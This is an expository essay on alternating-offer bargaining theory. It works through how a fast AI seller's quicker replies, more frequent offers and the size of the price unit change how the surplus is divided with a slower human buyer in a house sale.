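# Alternating-offer bargaining when one party can make offers far more often

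## How does alternating-offer bargaining divide a surplus?

Alternating-offer bargaining is a procedure in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain that neither can have without the other's consent. The party that receives an offer either accepts it, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes a counteroffer. This is game theorists' standard model of haggling over a price or a wage, and most of the theory descends from a 1982 paper by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In his model, both parties have a reason to agree because a deal next month is worth less to each of them than the same deal today.

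Because the division depends on delay, the model is also well suited to studying how much a bargainer gains by being faster. An AI system that negotiates with a person can read and answer an offer within a second, while the person may want an evening to think. Rubinstein's bargainers may differ in patience, but each waits equally long between refusing an offer and making the next one. We need to understand how they divide the surplus under that assumption before we can say what changes without it.

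In an example from the economist Abhinay Muthoo, the owner of a house values it at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £20,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from agreeing. A price of £60,000 splits the surplus equally, while £65,000 gives the seller three quarters of it. Suppose the seller is an AI system (A), the buyer is a human (H), and each knows both valuations. In formulas the surplus is 1, so a share of 0.6 for the AI means a gain of £12,000 and a price of £62,000.

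The two parties' valuations alone do not determine the price. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that for years economists attributed the rest to "bargaining ability" without analyzing it further. Rubinstein instead specified when each party can make or answer an offer, and worked out what two rational parties would do.

### Rubinstein's game

The AI opens by naming a price. If the buyer accepts, they trade at once. If she refuses, she names a price after a fixed interval τ, and the AI accepts or refuses. If the AI refuses, it makes the next offer after another interval τ, and they continue taking turns with no final round. (Ingolf Ståhl had earlier studied the same procedure, mostly in versions with a final round.) Past offers are not binding, and if the two never agree, both gain nothing.

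The value of an agreement to each party falls at a constant rate with calendar time, r_A for the AI and r_H for the human. A delay of length τ multiplies that value by the discount factor δ = e^(−rτ). Suppose that offers come a week apart, that the AI, or the owner for whom it sells, discounts at 5% a week, and that the buyer, who is about to start a job in the town, discounts at 10%. Then δ_A is about 0.951 and δ_H about 0.905, so a gain of £10,000 a week from now is worth £9,512 today to the seller and £9,048 to the buyer. These rates are far higher than any mortgage rate, which makes their effects easier to see. Because the rates apply to calendar time, computing a million times faster than a person does not make a machine lose money faster while it waits.

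Each party's share depends on what it can threaten, and the only threat in this game is to refuse an offer. Suppose both sides plan to propose £55,000 at every turn and to refuse anything worse for themselves. If the AI believes the buyer will follow her plan, it can do no better than offer £55,000, and she can do no better than accept. Each plan is a best reply to the other, which is all that a Nash equilibrium, the basic solution concept of game theory, requires. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) show in *A Course in Game Theory* that plans of this sort can support any division. But suppose the AI asks for £55,500. Accepting gives the buyer a gain of £14,500 now. Refusing gets her the house for £55,000 a week later, a gain of £15,000 that is worth £13,573 to her today. She would do better to accept, so her threat to refuse any price above £55,000 is not credible.

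She would, however, carry out her threat to refuse £68,000 if she expects the AI to accept a counteroffer of £63,000. She would be giving up a gain of £2,000 now for one of £7,000 next week, which is worth £6,334 today.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the refinement that rules out empty threats. It requires each party's strategy to be its best choice after every possible sequence of offers and refusals, including sequences that never occur when both parties follow their strategies (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*). Below, "equilibrium" means subgame-perfect equilibrium.

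### The two indifference conditions

If empty threats carry no weight, a proposer should offer the other side exactly what refusing is worth to it. More would be a gift, and less would bring a refusal and a lost week. Write x for the AI's share when the AI proposes, and y for the AI's share when the buyer proposes. The AI must be indifferent between accepting y now and getting x one interval later, and the buyer must be indifferent between accepting 1 − x now and getting 1 − y one interval later:

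y = δ_A · x

1 − x = δ_H · (1 − y)

Putting the first equation into the second gives 1 − x = δ_H − δ_A δ_H x, and so

x = (1 − δ_H) / (1 − δ_A δ_H).

If the buyer makes the first offer, the same formula gives her share, with the two discount factors exchanged. In the house sale, the AI makes the first offer and gets 0.683 of the surplus, or £13,664, so the price is £63,664 and the buyer gains £6,336. If she refused, she could propose a price of £62,997 a week later and gain £7,003, but that is worth £6,336 to her today, so she has no reason to refuse.

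With equal patience, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + δ). If both sides discount at 10% a week, the house sells for £60,500 when the AI opens and £59,500 when the buyer does. Opening is worth £1,000 because the other side must wait a week to make an offer. Becoming more patient always increases a party's share. If the buyer's discount factor stays fixed and the AI's approaches 1, the AI's share also approaches 1.

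In this equilibrium, the responder accepts the first offer. The counteroffer the responder could have made still determines the price, because its timing and terms determine what refusing is worth. A party's speed can therefore matter even when the first offer is accepted.

This shows only that one pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Rubinstein also proved that there is no other. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a proof from Shaked and Sutton's *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984), which studies a firm that bargains with its workers while unemployed outsiders stand by. They use this proof because it adapts well to variants of the game. The proof is as follows.

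Suppose there were many equilibria. Let M be the largest share the AI gets in any of them when it proposes, and m the smallest share the buyer gets in any of them when she proposes. (Strictly these are least upper and greatest lower bounds.) When the buyer proposes, the AI can hope for at most M by refusing, and only after an interval τ, so it has to accept any share above δ_A M. The buyer can thus secure at least 1 − δ_A M, which means m ≥ 1 − δ_A M. When the AI proposes, the buyer can refuse and get at least m an interval later, so she turns down anything below δ_H m, and M ≤ 1 − δ_H m. Combining the two,

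M ≤ 1 − δ_H (1 − δ_A M), hence M ≤ (1 − δ_H) / (1 − δ_A δ_H).

The right-hand side equals x, so no equilibrium gives the AI more than x. Repeating the same steps with "largest" and "smallest" exchanged shows that none gives it less. The buyer can always get 1 − x by refusing. These two shares add up to the whole surplus, and any delay would reduce it, so the parties must agree immediately.

### When offers follow each other quickly

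A week between offers is an arbitrary choice. With the same discount rates, 5% a week for the AI and 10% for the buyer, shorter and longer intervals give these prices:

| Time between offers | Price if the AI opens | Price if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | £64,614 | £61,965 |
| One week | £63,664 | £62,997 |
| One day | £63,381 | £63,286 |
| One hour | £63,335 | £63,331 |
| Limit | £63,333 | £63,333 |

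For a short interval, 1 − e^(−rτ) is very nearly rτ. The AI's share is then close to r_H τ / (r_A τ + r_H τ), the interval cancels, and in the frequent-offer limit the AI gets

r_H / (r_A + r_H),

two thirds of the surplus in this case. The advantage of opening, £2,649 when offers are four weeks apart, is down to about £4 at one hour and vanishes in the limit. Osborne and Rubinstein, in the 1994 textbook, describe it as a vestige of the extreme advantage that a party has when it alone makes offers. The absolute size of the discount rates cancels too. At 5% and 10% a year the limit would be the same £63,333, because only the ratio of the rates counts. (A fixed charge for each round, in place of a percentage, produces far more lopsided results.)

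The proof assumes that the parties can divide money as finely as they like. If they cannot, the result can fail as the interval between offers approaches zero. Binmore and colleagues show that if two parties split a dollar in whole cents and their common discount factor is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium outcome. A responder offered a cent less than she expects can credibly refuse, because she would lose less than a cent from a round of delay. In the house example, with both sides discounting at 10% a week, the same condition holds once offers come less than about five minutes apart if prices are in whole pounds, or less than about three seconds apart if they are in pence. Binmore and colleagues judged in 1989 that the smallest unit of money is usually worth less than the loss from a round of delay. That is still a fair guess when at least one party is a person, but it would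 be wrong for two programs trading offers every second.

### The link to Nash's solution

In 1950, John Nash left out the bargaining procedure and proposed that the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that party gets without a deal. For the house, that product is x(1 − x), which peaks at an equal split. A version with unequal weights maximises x^a · (1 − x)^b, which peaks at x = a/(a + b). Economists often call the weights a and b "bargaining power".

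Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the equilibrium of the alternating-offer game approaches a Nash solution as the incentive to settle becomes negligible. When that incentive is impatience and the surplus is measured in money, the weights are 1/r_A and 1/r_H. For the house, the weights are 20 and 10, so x^20 · (1 − x)^10 peaks at two thirds, which is also the frequent-offer limit.

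This follows from the indifference conditions. Moving from the AI's equilibrium offer to the buyer's multiplies the AI's share by δ_A. Since δ_A raised to the power 1/r_A is e^(−τ), this multiplies the AI's part of the weighted product by e^(−τ). The same move divides the buyer's share by δ_H, which multiplies her part by e^(+τ). The two effects cancel, so the weighted product is the same at both offers. The offers lie on either side of the division that maximizes the product, and both approach it as τ shrinks.

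The term "bargaining power" slightly overstates what these weights measure. Binmore and colleagues point out in the 1989 survey that one can describe the same preferences over money and time with a different discount factor, provided one changes the utility function to match. If both parties' preferences are described with the same discount factor, the weights become equal, but the price of the house doesn't change.

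### Risk of breakdown in place of impatience

The 1986 paper contains a second model, in which the parties do not mind waiting but worry that the talks may collapse. After every refusal, there is a probability p that an outside event ends the negotiation, such as the owner withdrawing the house or the bank withdrawing the buyer's loan. If a collapse leaves both sides with nothing and both care only about expected money, 1 − p replaces both discount factors and the opening party gets 1/(2 − p) of the surplus. With p at 10%, that is £10,526. As p goes to zero, the split becomes equal, because the same event threatens both sides.

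Attitudes to risk can still affect the split. Suppose the buyer is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of her gain, and the AI is risk-neutral. The AI's limiting share x then maximises x · √(1 − x), so the AI again gets two thirds, this time because the buyer is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

The division also depends on what each party would get if bargaining collapsed. Suppose the AI could then sell to a second buyer at £54,000, for a gain of £4,000. With risk-neutral parties, the limiting solution gives the AI that £4,000 and splits the remaining £16,000 equally, for a price of £62,000. The second buyer has a different effect if the AI can turn to him whenever it likes, rather than only after an accidental collapse. In the impatience model, the AI already gets £13,333 from the first buyer, so it can't credibly threaten to leave for £4,000, and the option doesn't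 change the price. The option matters only if the second buyer offers more than £63,333. If he offers £65,000, the first buyer has to match him.

Impatience and risk can also operate together. Binmore and colleagues let the talks break down at a rate λ per unit of time, which gives weights of 1/(λ + r_A) and 1/(λ + r_H). If a breakdown leaves both with nothing, the AI's share in the limit is

(λ + r_H) / (2λ + r_A + r_H).

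With no risk of breakdown, this is the familiar two thirds. At λ = 5% a week it falls to 0.6, a price of £62,000, and at 100% a week, when the talks have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting seven days, it is 0.51. As the shared risk of breakdown rises, the difference in the parties' patience matters less. The formula assumes that risk accumulates with time, whereas in the simpler model each refusal carries a risk p. If a party can refuse hundreds of times in an hour, the risk compounds with every refusal in the simpler model, but under this formula it depends only on the hour that has passed.

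### Why wait before countering?

The argument so far has relied on a fixed interval τ between offers, and Binmore and colleagues themselves ask why the bargainers would keep to it. A party that has just refused an offer gains nothing by waiting out the rest of the period, so it would counter at once if it could. Binmore and colleagues respond by letting τ shrink to zero, so that we no longer have to imagine the bargainers bound to a rigid timetable. They claim only that this weakens the objection.

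The reply depends on shortening the wait equally for both parties, which is reasonable for two people across a table who can both answer about as fast as they like. The weighted product was equal at the two offers because the same τ appeared in the AI's and the buyer's discount factors. But an AI seller may be ready to counter a second after it refuses an offer, while the buyer needs a day after she refuses one to settle on a price and send it. The argument for r_H / (r_A + r_H) then no longer holds, which leaves the question of how the surplus is divided when the wait shortens for only one party.

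## How does the split change when one side needs less time to reply?

When reply times are unequal, each party has its own refusal delay instead of the single interval τ. A party's refusal delay is the time from its refusal of an offer to the earliest moment the other side can accept its counteroffer. The buyer's refusal delay is D_H and the AI's is D_A. The two still take strict turns.

Let x_A be the share the AI keeps when it proposes, and y_H the share the buyer keeps when she proposes. A proposer still offers exactly what refusing is worth to the other side, so

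1 − x_A = e^(−r_H D_H) · y_H

1 − y_H = e^(−r_A D_A) · x_A

A buyer who refuses waits for D_H and then keeps y_H, and an AI that refuses waits for D_A and then keeps x_A. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x_A = (1 − e^(−r_H D_H)) / (1 − e^(−r_H D_H − r_A D_A)),

and when both delays are short this is very nearly

r_H D_H / (r_H D_H + r_A D_A).

If the delays are equal, they cancel, which leaves Rubinstein's r_H / (r_A + r_H). If they differ, each party's delay multiplies its discount rate, so a buyer who takes twice as long to counter gets the same share as one who is twice as impatient.

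The two equations also imply that x_A · (1 − e^(−r_A D_A)) equals y_H · (1 − e^(−r_H D_H)), because both equal x_A + y_H − 1. The left side is what the AI loses by waiting out its own refusal delay, and the right side is what the buyer loses by waiting out hers. In equilibrium, a refusal therefore costs both parties the same amount of money. A party that replies quickly loses very little on each pound, so its share must be much larger for the two losses to be equal.

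The formula doesn't include the AI's loss from waiting through the buyer's delay. That delay occurs only if she refuses an offer, and she decides whether to refuse based on her own loss from waiting. By the time her counteroffer arrives, the AI has already incurred its loss from her delay, so in deciding how to respond it considers only its own, much shorter, delay.

Shaked and Sutton's uniqueness proof carries over, because each step compares accepting an offer with refusing it and waiting out one's own delay. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022) gives a more general result. It lets the discount factor vary from round to round in any pattern and shows that the equilibrium is unique as long as the parties' preferences are consistent over time. Discounting at a constant rate per unit of calendar time meets this condition, so the result covers rounds that alternately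 last an hour and a second. Muthoo (1999) also notes in *Procedures*, a chapter of his bargaining textbook, that who makes offers, and when, can change the outcome significantly.

By the same argument as before, as the delays shrink with their ratio held fixed, the offers still converge on Nash's solution, the division that maximises the weighted product, now with weights of 1/(r_A D_A) and 1/(r_H D_H). The advantage of opening disappears in this limit, as it did with equal delays, but the advantage of replying faster remains.

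### An hour against a second

Suppose both sides read offers instantly, but the buyer takes an hour to send a counteroffer and the AI takes a second. Both discount at 10% a year. The buyer's refusal delay is 3,600 times the AI's, so she gets 1/3601 of the surplus. On the house, where the surplus is £20,000, she gains £5.55 and pays £69,994.45.

She accepts because she would do no better by refusing. Suppose she refuses and spends an hour on a counteroffer. The AI can reject it and ask for £69,994.45 again a second later. That second's delay costs the AI about 0.006 pence, so it will accept her counteroffer only if she asks for no more than 0.006 pence off the price. That discount is just enough to make up for waiting an hour for her gain of £5.55.

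The buyer's gain falls quickly as her reply time grows, with the AI's held at one second:

| Buyer's time to counter | Buyer's share | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 1/2 | £10,000 |
| One minute | 1/61 | £328 |
| Ten minutes | 1/601 | £33 |
| One hour | 1/3601 | £5.55 |
| One day | 1/86,401 | 23p |

Reply times affect the split only through their ratio. If better software cut the buyer's reply time from an hour to 3.6 seconds and the AI's from a second to a millisecond, she would still get £5.55. She could make up for her slowness by being more patient, but an equal split would require her to discount at 1/3600 of the AI's rate, or about 0.003% a year against its 10%.

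Computing speed affects the split only by shortening the refusal delay. In the house example, from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), the two parties can communicate only at 8.30 each morning. An AI seller that had its counteroffer ready one second after refusing an offer would still have to wait until the next morning to make it, as would the buyer. Both refusal delays would be one day, so with equal discount rates the surplus would again split almost evenly.

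A buyer with an outside option also gets more than £5.55. Suppose that after refusing any offer, she can leave the talks and buy another house for a gain of £4,000. The AI then has to leave her £4,000. The option affects the price only because she is slower, since against an equally fast seller she would get about £10,000 without it. Binmore and colleagues report in the 1989 survey that if a party can instead leave straight after the other side rejects its offer, there can be several equilibria. In some, the responder believes a threat that the offer is final, and in others the responder doesn't. Avner Shaked, who found this, had in mind markets where traders make binding deals quickly over the telephone.

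### Writing an offer and reading one

A person needs time to read an offer as well as to write one, and these have opposite effects on her share. A party's refusal delay is its own counteroffer time plus the other side's reading time:

D_H = c_H + e_A

D_A = c_A + e_H

Suppose the AI reads and writes instantly, while the buyer takes ten minutes to write a counteroffer and five to read one. If she refuses an offer at noon, she can send a counteroffer at 12.10, which the AI can accept at once. If the AI refuses an offer at noon, its counteroffer reaches her immediately, but she can't accept it until she has read it, at 12.05. Her refusal therefore delays a deal by ten minutes, and the AI's refusal delays it by five. The time she spent reading the current offer doesn't affect her choice, because she can't recover it by accepting or refusing.

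With equal discount rates, the share of an instant AI is

c_H / (c_H + e_H),

which is two thirds in this example. Other combinations give quite different prices:

| Buyer's writing time | Buyer's reading time | AI's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 1 minute | 14/15 | £68,667 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 5/6 | £66,667 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2/3 | £63,333 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1/2 | £60,000 |
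| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1/3 | £56,667 |

The AI takes no time to reply in any row, yet the buyer gets the larger share in the last one. In three of the rows she spends a total of fifteen minutes reading and writing, but the price varies by £12,000 across them. If she cuts her writing time from ten minutes to five, she gains £3,333, but if she instead cuts her reading time from five minutes to two, she loses the same amount, because the AI then loses less time when it refuses her offers.

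Reading time also makes the split less extreme when the buyer takes an hour to reply and the AI takes a second. If the buyer needs one minute to read each offer, the AI's refusal delay rises from 1 second to 61, and her gain rises from £5.55 to about £333. With ten minutes of reading, her gain would be about £2,860. The extreme split requires that she can judge an offer instantly but needs an hour to make a counteroffer. That might be true for a single price on a house she has already inspected, if she has to consult a spouse or a lender before naming a figure. It is much less plausible for a forty-page contract.

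Slow reading helps the buyer only if she really can't read faster. Once she has an acceptable offer, she would rather take it now than in five minutes, so she can't credibly threaten to delay. The hour she spends writing a counteroffer also helps her only if she can't shorten it. A perfectly rational buyer in this model has worked out every counteroffer before the talks begin, so the delay must come from something outside the model, such as needing someone else's approval or being away from her phone.

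Perry and Reny, in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, distinguish between the time a party must wait after its own offer and the time it needs to react to the other side's offer.

### Can 23 pence decide who gets £20,000?

A buyer who needs an hour to reply gets £5.55 of the £20,000, while a buyer who replies in a second, as the AI does, gets £10,000. In this model, the slower buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to £9,994 for a device that lets her reply in a second, even though an hour's delay on the whole £20,000 costs only about 23 pence at 10% a year.

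The algebra is correct. Muthoo (1999), in *The Rubinstein Model*, lists among the model's main insights that bargaining power depends on the relative size of the two parties' haggling costs, not their absolute size. He also points out that if haggling cost nothing, the outcome would be indeterminate, because neither side would have any reason to stop. Yet with costs of 23 pence for one side and 0.006 pence for the other, the model predicts an extremely lopsided split. This prediction deserves some suspicion because it depends so heavily on such small costs.

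Smith and Stacchetti (2005), in *Aspirational Bargaining*, give a reason for it. They describe Rubinstein's bargainers as taking turns at a "temporal monopoly". While one side's offer is on the table, the other can only accept it or let part of the surplus go to waste. In the example, the AI's monopoly lasts an hour and the buyer's a second. Smith and Stacchetti grant that this is a good description of negotiations in which the time cost of each round is prominent in the parties' minds. But where no procedure fixes the rounds, they argue, people may care about delay and still think the time it takes to reply is unimportant. A buyer may worry a great deal about whether she will be in the house by September without regarding an hour spent on an email as any part of that worry. (Their own model drops the rounds altogether.)

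The paper from which that work grew, Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, uses one of Rubinstein's own principles to argue against him. Rubinstein, drawing on Robert Aumann, holds that a model should capture how the players themselves understand the game. If two people will meet a fixed number of times, for example, a theorist should include the last meeting only if the players take it into account. Smith doubts that real bargainers feel that declining an offer destroys part of the pie. If they did, he argues, they would be "tripping over each other for the right to propose", and economists would have to explain long negotiations by too much talk rather than too little.

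That remark matters little when delays are short, because then it hardly matters who opens. In the example, making the first offer is worth 0.006 pence. The buyer should care far more about being able to counter quickly, which is worth £9,994, though it is unclear whether anyone haggling over a house values it that highly.

We can also ask how far ahead the parties must look for 23 pence to have this effect. Binmore and colleagues describe a way of solving such games by cutting them off after a finite number of rounds, working backwards, and then moving the cut-off further away. When the equilibrium is unique, it is the limit of these shorter games. Suppose, then, that both parties take it for granted that they will split the surplus equally if they still have no deal after a time T. Let h be the buyer's share at some point when it is the AI's turn to propose. One full exchange earlier, with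 a refusal by each side in between, her share is

h′ = e^(−r_H D_H) · [1 − e^(−r_A D_A) · (1 − h)].

Write h* for the share that this step leaves unchanged, which is the 1/3601 from before. Subtracting it from both sides gives

h′ − h* = e^(−r_H D_H − r_A D_A) · (h − h*).

With a common discount rate r, the exponent is r times the length of one exchange. Over all the exchanges that fit into T, the distance from h* therefore shrinks by a factor of e^(−rT), and the buyer's share today is

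h* + (1/2 − h*) · e^(−rT).

At 10% a year, this gives the following prices:

| Time until the expected equal split | Price today |
|---|---|
| One month | £60,083 |
| One year | £60,951 |
| Seven years | £65,031 |
| Thirty years | £69,497 |

If both parties were equally fast, the price would be £60,000 in every row, so the AI's speed is worth £83 when the parties look a month ahead. To win even half of the buyer's £10,000, the AI needs both parties to reason backwards through about seven years of hourly counteroffers, or some 60,000 exchanges, none of which moves the price by more than about 11 pence. Smith's question about what players have in mind is hard to dismiss here, since hardly anyone buying a house thinks about counteroffers years ahead.

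The prediction becomes more believable when delay is expensive. As before, a risk that the talks break down at a rate λ adds λ to both discount rates, and the AI's share for short delays becomes

(λ + r_H) D_H / ((λ + r_H) D_H + (λ + r_A) D_A).

A shared risk of breakdown evens out differences in patience but not differences in reply time. With equal discount rates the buyer still gets 1/3601, however large λ is. But a breakdown rate of 5% a week raises the cost of an hour's delay on £20,000 from 23 pence to about £6, and the parties need to look only about thirteen weeks ahead, instead of seven years, for the price to reach £65,000. An AI's speed should therefore matter more in a market where a rival may turn up any day than in one where delay costs only interest.

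### Prices in whole pence

The equilibrium offers in the example differ by 0.006 pence, which is too small an amount to pay. Binmore and colleagues used the example of a dollar divided into whole cents to show that a coarse unit of money can allow more than one equilibrium when both sides are equally patient and equally fast. When the delays are unequal, a coarse unit affects the two sides differently.

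Suppose both parties expect the buyer to gain some amount G, whoever proposes. If the AI offers her a penny less, she can take G minus a penny now or wait an hour for G. Waiting costs her the fraction 1 − e^(−r_H D_H) of G, about 0.00114%. She does better to refuse if that loss is smaller than a penny, which means

G < £0.01 / (1 − e^(−r_H D_H)), or about £876.

If the buyer asks for a penny more than G, the AI can refuse and get its expected share a second later. Waiting that second costs it at most 0.006 pence, so it always refuses. Neither side can gain by asking for more, and any G from £0 to about £876 is an equilibrium outcome.

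She can't get more than £876. Let M be the most she can get in any equilibrium when she proposes. When the AI proposes, she is sure to accept if it offers at most a penny more than e^(−r_H D_H) · M, which is what refusing is worth to her. When she proposes, the AI will therefore refuse an offer that gives it a penny less than it would get from that deal, because it can have the deal a second later. So M is at most e^(−r_H D_H) · M plus a penny, and solving for M gives £876.

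When prices must be in whole pence, the AI therefore gets at least £19,124, or about 96% of the surplus, but the theory no longer determines where its share falls between that and the full £20,000. The buyer may get nothing, £5.55 or £800. The AI also gains nothing more from speed once it can reply within about two and a half minutes, because any shorter delay loses it less than a penny on £20,000 at 10% a year. An AI that takes two minutes to make a counteroffer can therefore hold out for a penny as credibly as one that takes a millisecond, and the range of possible prices is the same for both.

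With a larger price unit, the AI's advantage disappears. The most the buyer could get reaches the full £20,000 once the smallest unit is about 23 pence, which is what an hour's delay on the whole surplus costs her. If the parties name prices in whole pounds, as people generally do for houses, every division of the surplus is an equilibrium, and the AI's speed guarantees it nothing. The size of the unit matters less when delay is more costly. If both parties discounted at 10% a week, an hour's delay on the full surplus would cost the buyer about £12, and with prices in pence she could get at most £16.80.

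The defence by Binmore and colleagues that a coin is usually worth less than a round of delay is weaker when one side replies within seconds, and so is a later defence. Smith recounts that Binmore used the Aumann–Rubinstein principle to dismiss the objection about whole cents, on the view that the smallest coin doesn't affect how bargainers see their situation. But a buyer notices a pound on the price of a house and doesn't notice what an hour's delay costs her at 10% a year. The AI can calculate the cost of a second to any number of decimal places, but it still has to name a price in units she can pay.

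All these results also assume that the AI makes only one counteroffer per turn. It replies within a second and then waits the hour that the buyer takes to respond, although only the rule of strict turns stops it from sending another offer in the meantime.

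## How does the split change when one side makes many offers for each offer of the other?

Suppose the AI makes k offers in a row, the buyer makes one, and the cycle repeats. The same interval τ follows every refusal, whoever made the offer. The buyer has to answer each offer before the next one comes, and she can't name a price until she has refused the AI's kth offer.

To find the split, work backwards from her turn. Let x be the AI's share when it makes the first offer of its run, and y_H the share the buyer keeps when she proposes. If she refuses the last offer of the run, she proposes one interval later, so that offer must leave her δ_H · y_H. The offer before it must leave her what she would get by waiting for the last one, which is δ_H² · y_H. Each step back adds another factor δ_H, so

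1 − x = δ_H^k · y_H

If the AI refuses her offer, its next run starts one interval later, so

1 − y_H = δ_A · x

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ_H^k) / (1 − δ_H^k δ_A).

With k = 1 this is Rubinstein's formula. In the frequent-offer limit, when even a whole cycle takes very little time, the AI's share becomes

k r_H / (k r_H + r_A).

If both sides have the same discount rate, the house sells for these prices in the limit:

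| AI offers per buyer offer | AI's share | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | £60,000 | £10,000 |
| 9 | 9/10 | £68,000 | £2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000/1,001 | £69,980 | £19.98 |

The AI gains most from its first few extra offers. A second offer per cycle is worth £3,333 to it, and the thousandth is worth about 2p.

Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, proves that the equilibrium division is unique for any fixed order of proposers, however irregular, and that an extra turn always raises a party's share. For equally patient parties, Mao also extends an idea of Shaked and Sutton's to describe the shares. If the parties refused every offer, the surplus would shrink with each interval, and each party's share equals the total amount that would be lost while that party is the proposer.

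Suppose offers come a day apart, both sides discount at 10% a week, and the AI makes nine offers for each one the buyer makes. The £20,000 surplus shrinks by £2,413 over the nine days when the AI proposes, and by another £249 on the tenth day, when the buyer proposes. Later cycles repeat these proportions with a smaller surplus, so the AI gets 2,413/2,662 of the total, or 90.6%, and the price is £68,126.

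The nine offers hardly differ. The AI would ask £68,126 in the first and £67,899 in the ninth, and the buyer would then propose £67,869. Rejecting all nine would gain her £257, just enough to make up for nine days of waiting.

The AI benefits because the buyer has to wait longer to make an offer. The formula for x is the same as for unequal reply times, with a refusal delay of kτ for the buyer and τ for the AI. The AI would get the same share if it made one offer and then neither side could make another for k − 1 rounds. If it made nine offers in the time that one used to take, the buyer's turn would come no later than before, and the extra eight offers would not increase the AI's share.

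Mao nevertheless treats the order of proposals as different in kind from patience, because the parties already have their patience when they start bargaining, while somebody may be able to choose the order. If the two discount factors add up to at least 1, as they do whenever a round of delay reduces the value of a deal by no more than half for either side, then for any division, some order of proposals leads to it. A website that controlled the order could in theory produce any price from £50,000 to £70,000.

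### Choosing the proposer by lot

A fixed run of k offers isn't necessary for this result. Suppose a draw before every offer decides who makes it, with probability q for the AI and 1 − q for the buyer. Let v be the AI's expected share before the draw. The parties agree at once, so hers is 1 − v. If the AI wins the draw, it leaves her δ_H (1 − v), which is what refusing is worth to her. If she wins, she leaves the AI δ_A v. So

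v = q · [1 − δ_H (1 − v)] + (1 − q) · δ_A v,

and solving for v gives

v = q(1 − δ_H) / [q(1 − δ_H) + (1 − q)(1 − δ_A)].

As the interval shrinks, this approaches q r_H / (q r_H + (1 − q) r_A). An AI that makes k offers for each offer by the buyer makes k/(k + 1) of all offers. If q equals that fraction, the limit is again k r_H / (k r_H + r_A).

If both sides are equally patient, v equals q however long the interval between offers. An AI that makes nine tenths of the offers can therefore expect £68,000 for the house. With daily draws and a discount rate of 10% a week, the price is £68,028 if the AI is drawn to make the offer and £67,745 if the buyer is.

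### Offers that arrive at random

People who exchange messages don't usually follow fixed rounds. *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) lets each party's chances to make an offer arrive at random times, at its own average rate. Ambrus and Lu suggest that a higher rate may come from the rules, or from the attention and resources a party can devote to the bargaining. An AI with no other tasks would have a high rate because it could devote all its attention to the bargaining.

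Call the rates λ_A and λ_H. (The plain λ in earlier formulas was the rate of breakdown.) Let V_A and V_H be what the game is worth to each party before any offer arrives. When the AI gets an opportunity, it offers the buyer V_H, because that is what she would have after refusing, and keeps 1 − V_H. The opportunity has therefore raised its payoff by

S = 1 − V_A − V_H.

An opportunity for the buyer raises her payoff by the same amount. While they wait, each party's loss from discounting must equal its expected gain from its own next opportunity:

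r_A V_A = λ_A S

r_H V_H = λ_H S

Solving these for V_A gives

V_A = (λ_A/r_A) / (1 + λ_A/r_A + λ_H/r_H).

With a common discount rate r, this is λ_A / (r + λ_A + λ_H). Ambrus and Lu derive this result for any number of parties when all must agree and the deadline is far off. If both offer rates rise together, S disappears and the AI's share again approaches k r_H / (k r_H + r_A), where k is now λ_A/λ_H.

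Suppose both sides discount at 10% a week, and the buyer gets an average of one opportunity a week to make an offer while the AI gets nine. Before anyone makes an offer, the AI's expected payoff is £17,822 and the buyer's is £1,980. The remaining £198 is the expected loss from waiting for the first offer. If the AI gets a thousand opportunities a week instead, the buyer's expected payoff falls to £19.98.

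In this version, the AI's extra offers don't delay the buyer's weekly opportunity to make one. But when the AI refuses her offer, it can expect to make its own in less than a day, so it has little reason to accept a low price. The AI shortens its own wait here, whereas it lengthened the buyer's in the game with runs of k offers, but only the ratio of the two waits affects the limiting price.

### Long-run proposal shares

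In *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010) prove a more general theorem that covers many ways of passing the turn among any number of parties, all of whom must agree. After each refusal, the talks break down with a fixed probability. If they continue, the next proposer is chosen at random, with odds that may depend on who proposed last. As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, with each party weighted by the fraction of all offers it would make in the long run.

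Their proof takes several pages of linear algebra, but for two parties who divide money a few lines are enough. Let p be the probability that a refusal ends the talks. If they survive, let g_H be the probability that the buyer makes the next offer after refusing one of the AI's, and g_A the probability that the AI makes the next offer after refusing one of hers. Write x for the AI's share when the AI proposes and y for the AI's share when the buyer proposes. By refusing, the buyer puts her share 1 − x at risk for the chance of a turn of her own, which would raise her share by x − y. The AI faces the same choice with y at stake. A proposer makes the other side indifferent, so

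p · (1 − x) = (1 − p) · g_H · (x − y)

p · y = (1 − p) · g_A · (x − y)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

y / (1 − x) = g_A / g_H.

As p approaches zero, x and y converge, and the AI's share approaches g_A / (g_A + g_H). This limit is also the AI's long-run share of the proposals, because over a long negotiation the turn must pass from the AI to the buyer as often as it passes back.

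It follows that in the limit the grouping of the offers doesn't affect the price. While there is still an appreciable risk of breakdown, it does. Here the AI always makes nine tenths of the offers, and each refusal ends the talks with a probability of 1%:

| How the turn passes | Price on the AI's turn | Price on the buyer's turn |
|---|---|---|
| AI averages nine offers in a row, buyer makes one | £68,018 | £67,838 |
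| A fresh draw before every offer | £68,020 | £67,820 |
| AI averages 90 in a row, buyer averages ten | £68,167 | £66,500 |

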